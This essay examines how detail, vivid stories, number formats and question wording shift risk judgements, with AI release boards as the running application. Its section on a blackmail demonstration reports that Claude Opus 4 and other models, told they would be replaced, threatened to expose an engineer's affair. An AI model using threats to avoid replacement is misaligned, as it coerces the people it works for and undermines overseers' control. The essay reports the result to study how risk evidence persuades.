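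People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step a probability above 80% can't get an overall probability above 51% with three steps, 26% with six or 11% with ten, however strong the evidence. Finally, the harm might happen even if one of the steps doesn't. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises.

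Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He thought the report's style of argument was biased towards predicting survival, because catastrophe required every premise to be true and a single false one meant survival. He suggested also listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance will put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5% if catastrophe requires three steps, and at 87.5% if survival requires three.

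Carlsmith replied that some events do require several things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He argued that nobody should estimate the probability of such an event in a single step, because compressing an argument can hide how much it requires. He also doubted that survival requires everything on a list like Soares's, since humanity might survive with some of it missing. His preferred remedy is to identify whatever links the steps, such as general incompetence in the world's response, and make it a separate premise.

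Carlsmith tried shorter versions of his argument and versions phrased in terms of survival, and they all implied a risk of about 5%. This is weak evidence that the format made no difference, because he had already settled on his six premises and deliberately kept the numbers consistent. A better test would be to give the three-premise and six-premise versions to separate groups of people.

But most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith came from their different views about AI rather than the number of steps, as Soares said. When Soares put his own probabilities (85%, 95% and 95%) into Carlsmith's three-step version, he got 77%. Carlsmith got about 5% for the same three steps.

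Carlsmith's defence of step-by-step estimates is convincing as long as every step is necessary and the estimator really does assume the earlier steps have happened when judging each later one. Soares's suggestion would be a useful check for a release decision. A board could estimate the probability of the chain that leads to harm and, separately, of the chain that leads to a year without an incident. If the first comes to 2% and the second to 70%, the missing 28% means that at least one of the chains is wrong or leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome.

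The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing the routes to a harm can instead make the risk seem too large, because small overestimates for each route add up, as they do in the random-noise account.

### Predicting the direction of the effect

Whether detail raises or lowers a judged risk depends mainly on whether the document lists routes or steps, whether its examples are typical, whether it supplies the probabilities or leaves the reader to judge them, and whether it unpacks the harm or the safe outcome. The table assumes that the reader learns nothing new from the detail. The predictions for unpacking the safe outcome are mostly inferences, which assume that a reader who finds safety more likely will find harm less likely. A real document may combine several of these features, and there is little evidence on which would have the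 most influence on the reader's judgment.

| Type of detail | Judged risk if the document unpacks the harm | Judged risk if the document unpacks the safe outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes that the reader judges one by one and adds up | Rises | Falls | Many experiments |
| Necessary steps that the reader judges one by one and multiplies | Usually falls | Usually rises | Arithmetic and argument |
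| A few typical examples and "any other" | Changes little | Changes little | Experiments with conflicting results |
| Untypical examples with weak evidence behind them | Falls | Rises | Experiments, mostly on everyday topics |
| Untypical examples with strong evidence behind them | Rises | Falls | Experiments, mostly on everyday topics |
| All the routes, with a stated total but no separate probabilities | Rises slightly | Falls slightly | Two experiments on health risks |
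| All the routes, with a probability for each | Falls, often because of a few readers | Rises, often because of a few readers | Experiments on good and bad outcomes |
| All the routes, with a probability for each and a pie chart | Falls less, or not at all | Rises less, or not at all | Two experiments on health risks |

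## Vivid scenarios and concrete stories

Detail can also make a risk easier to picture. Vividness is how concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture a description is. Writers increase it with pictures, personal stories, metaphors and emotive words, according to *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016). A developer could warn that a cyberattack might "interrupt a city's water supply" or, more vividly, that it might "leave every tap in the city dry".

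Vividness is different from unpacking, which would mean listing the ways to interrupt the supply, and from new information, such as a report that testers got the model to write code for disabling the pumps. New information ought to change the reader's estimate. Stories tend to mix all three. Adding a sacked engineer, a stolen password and a heatwave makes the text more vivid, but the text then describes a narrower event, which can't be more likely than an interruption of any kind.

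### How vividness could raise an estimate

One explanation is that vivid material is easier to remember, and people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how far this can mislead people. Students had a minute to list seven-letter words of a given form. They listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many such words would appear in four pages of a novel. Their median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

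For events that have never happened, including most AI catastrophes, people can't rely on memory alone and may judge likelihood by how easily they can imagine the event.

People also use their feelings as a guide to risk, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. If a description frightens them, they may conclude that the danger is likely. Fear could also change a release decision without changing the estimate. Suppose the board with the 10% threshold estimates an 8% chance of a serious incident. If it decides after hearing a moving story that a wrongful release would be 15 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, instead of nine times, its threshold falls to about 6% and it refuses.

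The evidence for the memory explanation is mixed. Blondé and Girandola describe one experiment in which vivid material influenced judgements only after a delay, when people had to rely on what they remembered. In another, photographs affected both memory and judgement, but the change in memory did not account for the change in judgement.

### Stories that seem likelier than the events they contain

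If a story includes an event and adds something to it, the story can't be more probable than the event alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second answer. Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, and the students seem to have judged resemblance instead of probability.

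A story can also seem likely because it supplies a cause. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The table gives the averages (geometric means) for that question and two similar ones:

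| Event | Added detail | Who judged it | Event alone | Event with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

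The forecasters gave the invasion story more than three times the probability of the plain event. This difference wouldn't matter to a board that refuses release at 10%, because both figures are far below that threshold. It would matter to a regulator with a limit of 0.3%, which is closer to the probabilities people discuss for catastrophic risks.

Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive or cause tends to raise the estimated probability of an event when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely by itself and isn't the first thing a reader would think of. They suggest that the oil result was smaller because people imagining a fall in consumption will already have thought of higher prices. By the same reasoning, an AI misuse story would be most persuasive if it included a plausible motive that the board hadn't considered.

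Each forecaster judged only one description, so those who saw the plain event may have forgotten about Poland. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the story helped the other forecasters avoid that oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible. But they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, because a writer can always make a story more coherent by adding guesses, and each guess makes the story less likely to be true.

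### Doctors and two-step outcomes

Tversky and Kahneman also tested 103 hospital doctors on the symptoms of particular patients. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but hardly ever partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who were asked, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have other symptoms too, so they hadn't read "partial paralysis" as meaning paralysis alone.

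*Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) surveyed 215 doctors about outcomes that required two things to happen. In one survey, 67 obstetricians read about a baby arriving brow first. For a normal delivery, the baby had to turn and the mother then had to deliver it in the new position. The obstetricians estimated the chance of a normal delivery, then the chance of each step. In another survey, 84 lung specialists estimated the chance that a biopsy would reveal cancer, which required the patient to have cancer and the biopsy to find it.

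| Survey | Doctors who committed the fallacy | Average overestimate of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, whole judged first | 50 of 67 (75%) | 12.8 points |
| Biopsy, whole judged first | 73 of 84 (87%) | 19.8 points |
| Delivery, steps judged first | 45 of 64 (70%) | 18.0 points |

The overestimate is each doctor's probability for the whole minus the product of that doctor's probabilities for the steps. Judging the steps first did not significantly reduce the number of errors, and only one doctor in the three surveys gave exactly the product. The error count is slightly too high because it includes most doctors who gave the whole the same probability as one of its steps. But it also misses some large errors. A doctor who gave each of two steps 70% and the whole 69% would not be counted, although the correct answer was 49%. University of Utah Health (2022) cautions that doctors might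 answer differently when caring for real patients.

These cases contained no colourful detail and no unusual symptom, so vividness can't explain the errors, and the study is weak evidence about stories. Arkes and colleagues conclude that the doctors either didn't know that they should multiply or didn't recognise when to do it. That matters for safety cases that describe harm as a chain of steps. If a board gives each of two necessary steps a 30% chance, the risk is 9% and it should release the model. A board that judged the whole chain directly and overestimated it by 12.8 points would put the risk at almost 22% and refuse. Critics of Carlsmith's six-step estimate worry that multiplying produces figures that are too low, but these doctors' figures were too high because they didn't multiply.

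### What readers mean by "probable"

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that many of these people made no mistake. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported, and "and" sometimes means something closer to "or". On this view, people who call the feminist bank teller more probable are saying that the description fits her better, which is true.

One way to test this is to offer people bets, which avoids the word "probable." Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up within 20 rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. When students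 chose a bet about Linda, 56% still made the error, a lower rate than with "probable."

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, instead asked 1,032 Americans to estimate how many out of 100 people like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 9.9 in the group asked about "bank tellers", 18.8 in the group asked about "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 in the group asked about the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists". Both phrases with "and" raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the effect.

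The same experiment included James, an artistic college dropout from a bohemian family. People guessed that 18.4 out of 100 men like James were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. The conjunction fallacy evidently depends on the story, so a detailed scenario in a safety case won't necessarily produce it.

Doctors may also be answering a different question from the one they were asked. Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018) found that a significant number of doctors judged a pair of hypotheses more likely than either hypothesis alone. The researchers think these doctors were judging how strongly the clinical signs and the diagnosis supported each other. That would make the doctors' reasoning more defensible, but the same kind of answer could still mislead a release decision. If a board member reports how believable a story is and the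 board compares the answer with a 10% probability threshold, the board may make the wrong choice.

### Whether vividness persuades

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages are more persuasive and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Later work suggested that the effect was an illusion. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, but it changed their attitudes no more. In another experiment, listeners agreed less with a concrete recorded editorial than with an abstract one, perhaps because the colourful details distracted them from the argument.

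Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, and intentions to act by 0.39. With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 59% of the time. The effect varied across studies with how much people remembered, how much they thought about the message and whether its topic was positive or negative.

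These averages are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola found 57 suitable articles but could use only 27, because they couldn't get the full text or the necessary figures for the rest. They had to exclude experiments that reported a non-significant result without the underlying averages, which are the ones most likely to have found little or no effect. When an experiment had several levels of vividness, they also compared only the highest and the lowest.

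Careful reading might not protect a board from the influence of vivid writing, since in one of the experiments vividness made a difference only when the researchers had asked people to think hard about the message. Vivid writing can also work against its author. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* proposes that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information it brings to mind is favourable. If that is right, a developer who vividly describes how its monitoring caught an attacker may leave the board thinking about attackers. None of this research measured approval of a hazardous system, so the size of the effect on a board is unknown.

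### One victim or many

Charities often tell the story of a single child because people are thought to give more to help one identified person than many strangers, which is called the identifiable victim effect. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, which reports two experiments on charitable giving, links the effect to how donors picture and feel about the victims. Because the effect concerns willingness to help, in a release decision it would be more likely to change how bad an incident seems than how probable it seems.

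Identifying a specific victim has at best a small effect on how people respond. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the existing studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identification explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated part of a 2007 study with 1,004 people and found no effect, although the donations were hypothetical.

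Tabi Ward and her colleagues tested the idea on AI risks, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises the results. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

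Concern rose after both versions, and it rose more after the stories about individuals. But the difference was only 0.06 on the scale of concern, and given the margin of error it could have been almost nothing or nearly twice that. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, which accounted for about two thirds of the difference in a statistical model. This doesn't prove that vividness was the cause, because the two versions also contained different information. For example, one person's story doesn't tell readers how many people a technology has harmed.

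The participants were members of the public, who the researchers say may not resemble the people who make decisions about AI safety. They also were not asked to approve or refuse anything. Someone can become more worried about AI-designed chemical weapons and still support releasing a model that has no skill in chemistry. Others may already be so worried, or so relaxed, that slightly more or less concern would not change their choice. One commenter on the post warned that very specific stories can backfire and that studies like this are easy to overgeneralise.

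### The blackmail demonstration

The best-known vivid result in AI safety comes from a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) describes how the company had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails revealed that the firm was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere then put 16 models from various developers in similar situations. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, all of them resorted to blackmail, many consistently.

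Willison (2026) quotes an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. This is one person's account of the purpose. Anthropic released the code and invited others to repeat the experiments and look for remedies, which suggests it had scientific aims too.

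There is a good case for demonstrations like this. A policymaker who has never imagined an AI system acting against its owners may in effect treat that as impossible, and an abstract warning may not change that. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to them. The blackmail demonstration also provides new information about what the models can do, because they wrote the threats themselves, and other researchers can check the result.

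It also gave researchers a problem to work on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas.

The first objection concerns the test's design. The researchers gave each model a goal, a threat to that goal and a convenient way to remove the threat. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes these exact scenarios as unlikely but possible in the real world, and predicts that similar situations will become more likely as companies use AI more widely. The test therefore shows how models behave in such a situation without measuring how often one will arise.

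A release decision depends on both how often a model misbehaves in a given situation and how often that situation arises. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of situations like the one demonstrated. If its users will create ten of them in a year, the board should expect about eight cases of blackmail. If there is only a 1% chance that even one will arise, the risk is 0.8%, and a board with a 10% threshold should release the model. The demonstration is equally memorable in both cases, and a reader who can easily picture the blackmail may never ask how often such situations will arise.

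Choosing tests for their effect on an audience can also distort the evidence. If researchers try many scenarios and publicise the most shocking, readers will get a worse impression than the full results would give. People may also suspect the motives of a company that advertises how dangerous its own product is. *Security expert* (Crilly, July 2026) reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its AI were pure hype.

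A famous test can later give false reassurance. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there but not in separate audits. A developer could truthfully write that its new model does not blackmail anyone in the well-known experiment, and a board that remembers the original story may be more reassured than it should be.

On balance, the demonstration was worth publishing because it showed that a danger many people had dismissed was possible, but it is much less useful for estimating risk. A developer that includes it in a safety case should also report how many scenarios the researchers tried, how often the model misbehaved in ordinary ones, and how often the developer expects users to create the conditions that led to blackmail.

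## Percentages, frequencies, verbal labels and the way the question is asked

A developer can report the same estimated rate of misbehavior in several ways. If a model gives harmful help in 0.1% of conversations, the developer could also write "1 in 1,000 conversations". If it expects 10 million conversations a year, it could write "10,000 incidents in 10 million conversations", which sounds the worst of the three.

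A percentage can also leave the reader unsure what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because only the first names the group. "A 0.1% chance of misuse" is unclear in the same way, since it could refer to conversations or to users. If each user has 50 conversations a year and incidents occur at random, a rate of 0.1% of conversations means that nearly 5% of users will have at least one incident a year.

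A board that is given only a rate per conversation has to calculate the risk for the whole year before it can compare that risk with an annual threshold. Suppose each conversation has a one in 100 million chance of leading to a serious incident. Over 10 million conversations a year, the chance of at least one serious incident is 9.5%, so a board with a 10% threshold releases the model. Over 20 million conversations, the chance is 18%, and the board refuses.

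### Discharging a psychiatric patient

The best-known experiment comparing percentages with counts concerned whether to discharge a patient. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess patients for the legal system, read another expert's assessment of a patient, Mr Jones. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients were estimated to commit an act of violence, and others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) reports that 41% of clinicians refused to discharge him after reading the count, compared with 21% after reading the percentage. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a fifth of the clinicians would have decided differently after reading the other version.

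Follow-up studies suggested this happened because the percentage made people think of one man who would probably not hurt anyone, while the count brought to mind images of violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Readers told about 20 violent patients can picture those 20 and easily ignore the 80 harmless ones.

Psychologists call this denominator neglect, and it occurs with harmless subjects too. In a 1994 experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance. In a 1997 study, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 people out of every 10,000 as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, although the second disease is nearly twice as deadly.

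The discharge study can't show which group of clinicians was right. By the threshold formula, refusing discharge at a 20% risk of violence makes sense if a clinician thinks releasing a violent patient is at least four times as bad as detaining a harmless one. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about that, but their judgment should not depend on whether they read "20%" or "20 out of every 100".

### Later tests of the format effect

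A follow-up, *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002), surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Among those who worked in forensic facilities, but not among the others, counts again led to more cautious decisions, and so did vivid descriptions of the violence. Perhaps they had more frightening cases to remember. If so, AI company board members who have dealt with real incidents might react most strongly to counts, but this is a guess based on a subgroup difference, which can easily arise by chance.

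*Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments* did not find the effect among 403 American judges, who read about a person who might be sent to a psychiatric hospital against their will. The judges ruled equally strictly whether the risk was given as a category, a percentage or a count. The study used five kinds of message, so if the judges were evenly divided, about 80 saw each. That would usually be enough to detect a 20-point gap like the one in 2000, but not a 5-point gap. Only 18% of the judges invited took part.

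Misuraca, Faraci and Scaffidi Abbate (2022), in *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They adapted the discharge scenario for 114 Italian students, who rated the patient's risk at 2.66 out of 7 after reading a count and 3.26 after reading a percentage. The study is a poor replication because the percentage version began "Of every 100 patients", so both groups had 100 people to picture. The researchers also call the difference significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06.

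*A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which 240 people were told about the side effects of a new arthritis painkiller as counts, percentages or words. The format made no difference to whether they would join a trial of the drug.

The striking figures from 2000 are a poor guide to how much a count would sway a board, because one later study found the effect in some clinicians and two others found no effect on people's choices.

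### Rates and total numbers

A developer can also drop the denominator and report only the total. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, tested this during the covid-19 pandemic. Americans imagined an urgent business trip to a country of one billion people where 100,000 were currently infected, which is one person in 10,000. In one experiment, 398 people rated the risk of travelling there from 0 to 100:

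| How the document gave the infection rate | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 26.9 |
| 0.0001 (100,000 people in total) | 32.2 |
| 100,000 people in total (0.0001) | 30.4 |
| 100,000 people in total | 48.8 |

Everyone knew the population size, so all four groups had the same information. Those who saw only the total were also the least willing to travel. Adding the decimal lowered the rating almost to the level for the decimal alone.

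But the decimal may have misled people more than the total did. Of the 94 people who saw only "0.0001", 68 could not pick the right number of infections, and 60 of those guessed too low. Some of them were probably calm because they had misread the figure. When Jie replaced the decimal with "1 in 10,000", the ratings were closer together, at 36.9 and 45.5, and adding the frequency to the total no longer reduced the rating.

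Scaling up both numbers in a frequency had little effect. On a five-point scale, average ratings stayed between 2.4 and 2.6 for frequencies from "1 in 10,000" to "1,000 in 10,000,000". They rose to about 2.9 when the first number reached 10,000, but the rise was significant only on a one-sided test. Other researchers have found that "1 in 200" can seem riskier than "5 in 1,000", the reverse of what denominator neglect predicts. This may be because readers imagine themselves as the one person affected.

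It is sensible for a safety case to give both the rate and the expected total, along with the number of conversations they are based on. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* took a similar approach to individual risks of death. It used percentages throughout but also gave the main figure once as a frequency, to balance the different impressions that the two forms give.

### "Low risk" and "very unlikely"

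Many writers avoid numbers altogether. For *How do family physicians communicate about cardiovascular risk?*, Neuner-Jehle, Senn and colleagues (2011) recorded 70 consultations about heart disease and found that in 73% of them the doctor described the risk only in words.

Readers attach different probabilities to the same words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, tried to prevent this by defining its terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In a 2009 study and a larger 2014 study covering 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended.

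Suppose "very unlikely" in a safety case means a 5% chance of a serious incident. A board member who reads it as 15% will want to refuse release, while another who reads it as 2% will approve. The two may argue about the model without noticing that they interpreted the phrase differently. A language model used to summarise the document may introduce yet another interpretation. Budescu's team found that printing the range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

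Even a well-defined label can be too broad for the decision. If "medium risk" covers everything from 5% to 20%, a board with a 10% threshold can't tell whether the model's risk is above or below it. The problem is worse for catastrophes. The climate panel's most extreme term for a small chance, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, which includes both one in 200 and the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* similarly criticizes low, medium and high bands for hiding differences in risk between patients in the same band.

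In an experiment that Ashley Batastini and colleagues published in 2019, 155 former jurors listened to a psychologist's testimony about a defendant's risk of violence. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises the results. Jurors who heard only that the defendant was a "medium risk" severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent, as did those who heard only about the treatment and supervision he needed. Jurors who heard a number gave estimates close to it, whether or not they also heard the label, and adding a bar chart made no difference.

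The format did not change the jurors' decisions about sentencing or release. Each of the six groups had only about 26 jurors, though, and the researchers suggest that the seriousness of the crime may have mattered more than the testimony about risk.

When the evidence can't support a precise figure, a writer can give a range such as "between 5% and 20%", which is better than a label that hides the estimate and leaves each reader to invent another. Some psychologists who assess offenders have a fair reason for avoiding numbers. They doubt that research can support a precise figure, and they worry that "14%" would mislead a court into thinking that it can. Judges seem content with this, since those in the study of 403 rated categories as more useful evidence than percentages or counts.

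### Stating a range

Officials often leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested whether it does in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. In December 2020 they told 2,165 British adults about a hypothetical covid-19 vaccine. Some saw a single figure for how safe or effective it was, and others saw the same figure with a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limits of the data.

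The interval did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Everyone then read an update in which the vaccine had done worse than the original estimate, though still just within the interval. People who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine and were more willing to take it than people who had seen only the single figure.

The earlier studies that Stedtnitz and colleagues review had more mixed results. In one, people were less willing to act on climate change when they saw the probability of extreme weather as a range. In another, forecasts that included uncertainty led people to take more appropriate precautions. Fairly consistently, readers react worst when the uncertainty comes from experts disagreeing, and describing uncertainty in words damages trust more than giving a numerical range.

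Reporting a range may help a developer that wants to be candid. If a safety case puts the chance of an incident at 4%, with a range of 1% to 9%, and later evidence points to 8%, the board has less reason to feel deceived than if it had read only "4%". This is an inference from research on members of the public judging a medicine that might protect them.

In the vaccine study, a range succeeded if people kept believing the figure, but a board reading about a hazardous system should sometimes believe a figure less when the range is wide. If readers note the range without adjusting their confidence, they are neglecting the weight of the evidence, as the students in Griffin and Tversky's study did. The observed failure rate is zero after either 300 or 3,000 trials without a failure, so only the upper end of the range shows the difference.

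A regulator could deal with this by applying its limit to the upper end of the range instead of the middle. This would be stricter than the expected-cost formula, which uses one overall probability, but it would give developers a reason to run more trials.

### Success rates and failure rates

"The model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests" and "the model complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests" describe the same test result. People tend to prefer the positive version. For example, they rate beef more highly when it is labeled 75% lean instead of 25% fat. This may be because positive words bring good things to mind, or because readers take the wording as a hint about what the writer thinks.

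*Shaping Choices* (2025) tested how positive and negative wording affected decisions about going ahead with a dangerous action. The participants, 274 American undergraduates, read about a military operation that might kill civilians, either an attack on a militant leader or an attempt to deal with explosives in a village. Some read that the operation had a 50% chance of success, and others that it had a 50% chance of failure. Those who read about success rated the operation more desirable on average (6.43 versus 5.88). The wording made no significant difference to participants' yes-or-no decisions about the operation.

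A yes-or-no answer gives less information than a rating. With about 137 people in each group, the share saying yes had to differ by about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed an effect that would matter to a closely divided board.

The same experiment compared a briefing full of military jargon with one that an AI system had simplified. The simplified briefing raised the average desirability rating from 5.74 to 6.48, a bigger increase than changing "failure" to "success" produced. People in the AI group read both versions, so the extra reading might account for some of the difference. Even so, a developer that adds a plain summary to a technical safety case may make the release seem more desirable as well as making the safety case easier to understand.

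### "How safe?" or "how dangerous?"

The question a board is asked can also affect its judgement. For *Should I Judge Safety or Danger?*, Stephensen, Schulze and colleagues (2021) ran six studies with 1,599 experienced backcountry skiers, who ski away from prepared slopes and have to watch for avalanches. Some skiers judged how safe hypothetical slopes were, and others judged how dangerous they were. Both groups also said whether they would ski each slope.

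Skiers who judged how safe the slopes were thought them less safe than skiers who judged how dangerous they were, and were therefore less likely to want to ski. If positive words simply brought good things to mind, asking "how safe?" should have produced the more reassuring answers.

Stephensen and colleagues think the wording of a question affects which evidence people look for. Someone who wonders how safe a slope is looks for signs of safety, finds few, and concludes that it is not very safe. If they wonder how dangerous it is instead, they look for signs of danger, find few, and conclude that it is not very dangerous. The people who knew little about the freezing points of alcohol and gasoline seem to have made a similar mistake.

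A shortage of evidence should matter most on slopes where the risk is unclear, so it does not easily explain why the effect also appeared on slopes that were plainly safe or plainly dangerous. Part of the gap could come from the words themselves, since "not very dangerous" need not mean "very safe", but that would not explain the change in whether people wanted to ski.

If boards behave like skiers, they will refuse deployment more often when asked "is this model safe enough?" than when asked "is this model too dangerous?", even before anyone decides who bears the burden of proof. But other research gives a reason not to rely on this. In a 2013 study, the positive question produced more optimistic answers. People predicted longer lives for themselves when judging their chances of living to a certain age than when judging their chances of dying by it. Comerford and Robinson (2017) replicated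 that result, then asked people to complete the sentence "I expect to live to age…" or "I expect to die by age…". This time the effect reversed, and people completing the "die by" sentence gave the later age.

The units in which people are asked to estimate a risk can also change their estimate. In January 2020, before official covid-19 figures had become routine, Jie asked 119 people in China how many of the country's 1.4 billion inhabitants would eventually catch the disease, and how many in every 100,000 would. Nearly two thirds gave two answers that contradicted each other, and most of these people gave a rate that implied more cases than their total. A board might likewise estimate a lower risk when asked for "incidents per year" than when asked for "incidents per million conversations".

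A company can at least ask the same question about each release. If the board rated the last model's danger and now rates the new model's safety, nobody can tell how much of the change in the board's ratings comes from the model rather than the question.

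## Whether a changed judgement changes the decision

Many of the experiments on wording measured people's judgements rather than their actions. A changed estimate reverses a release decision only if it crosses the decision threshold, which may not happen often. Suppose a company refuses to release any model with an estimated risk of 10% or more, and it reviews 20 models with estimates spread evenly from 0% to 40%. A frightening description that adds four percentage points to every estimate would change the decision for about two models.

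Real estimates may not be spread so evenly. If a developer adds safeguards only until its model just passes, many estimates will be slightly below 10%, where a few extra points are most likely to change the decision.

This arithmetic assumes that people compare an estimate with a threshold. Studies of doctors suggest that they often decide in some other way.

### Irrelevant numbers and a suspected blood clot

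Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have considered, even if the number is irrelevant. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, tested whether anchoring also affects which treatment doctors choose. They surveyed 191 family doctors in Iowa about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain, a slight fever and shortness of breath. She might have had a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the lung.

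Some doctors first said whether the chance of an embolism was above or below 1%, and the others said whether it was above or below 90%. They then gave their own estimate and ticked the steps they would take. The average estimate was 23% among doctors who had considered 1% and 53% among those who had considered 90%.

The doctors' treatment choices hardly varied with the anchor. The researchers scored each doctor 1 for waiting, 2 for ordering tests, and 3 for giving medication or admitting the patient to hospital. The relationship between the anchor and this score was −0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

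One likely reason is that 112 of the 174 doctors with a score chose tests and nothing stronger, which is reasonable at either 23% or 53%. A doctor who can wait, test or treat has one threshold for testing and another for treating, and the two can be far apart. De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) estimated both for general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*. For a sore throat that might be a streptococcal infection, the doctors began testing at a probability of 16% and treating at 88%. For suspected appendicitis, the figures were 52% and 69%. A doctor using these thresholds would test the sore throat at both 23% and 53%, but would test for appendicitis only at 53%.

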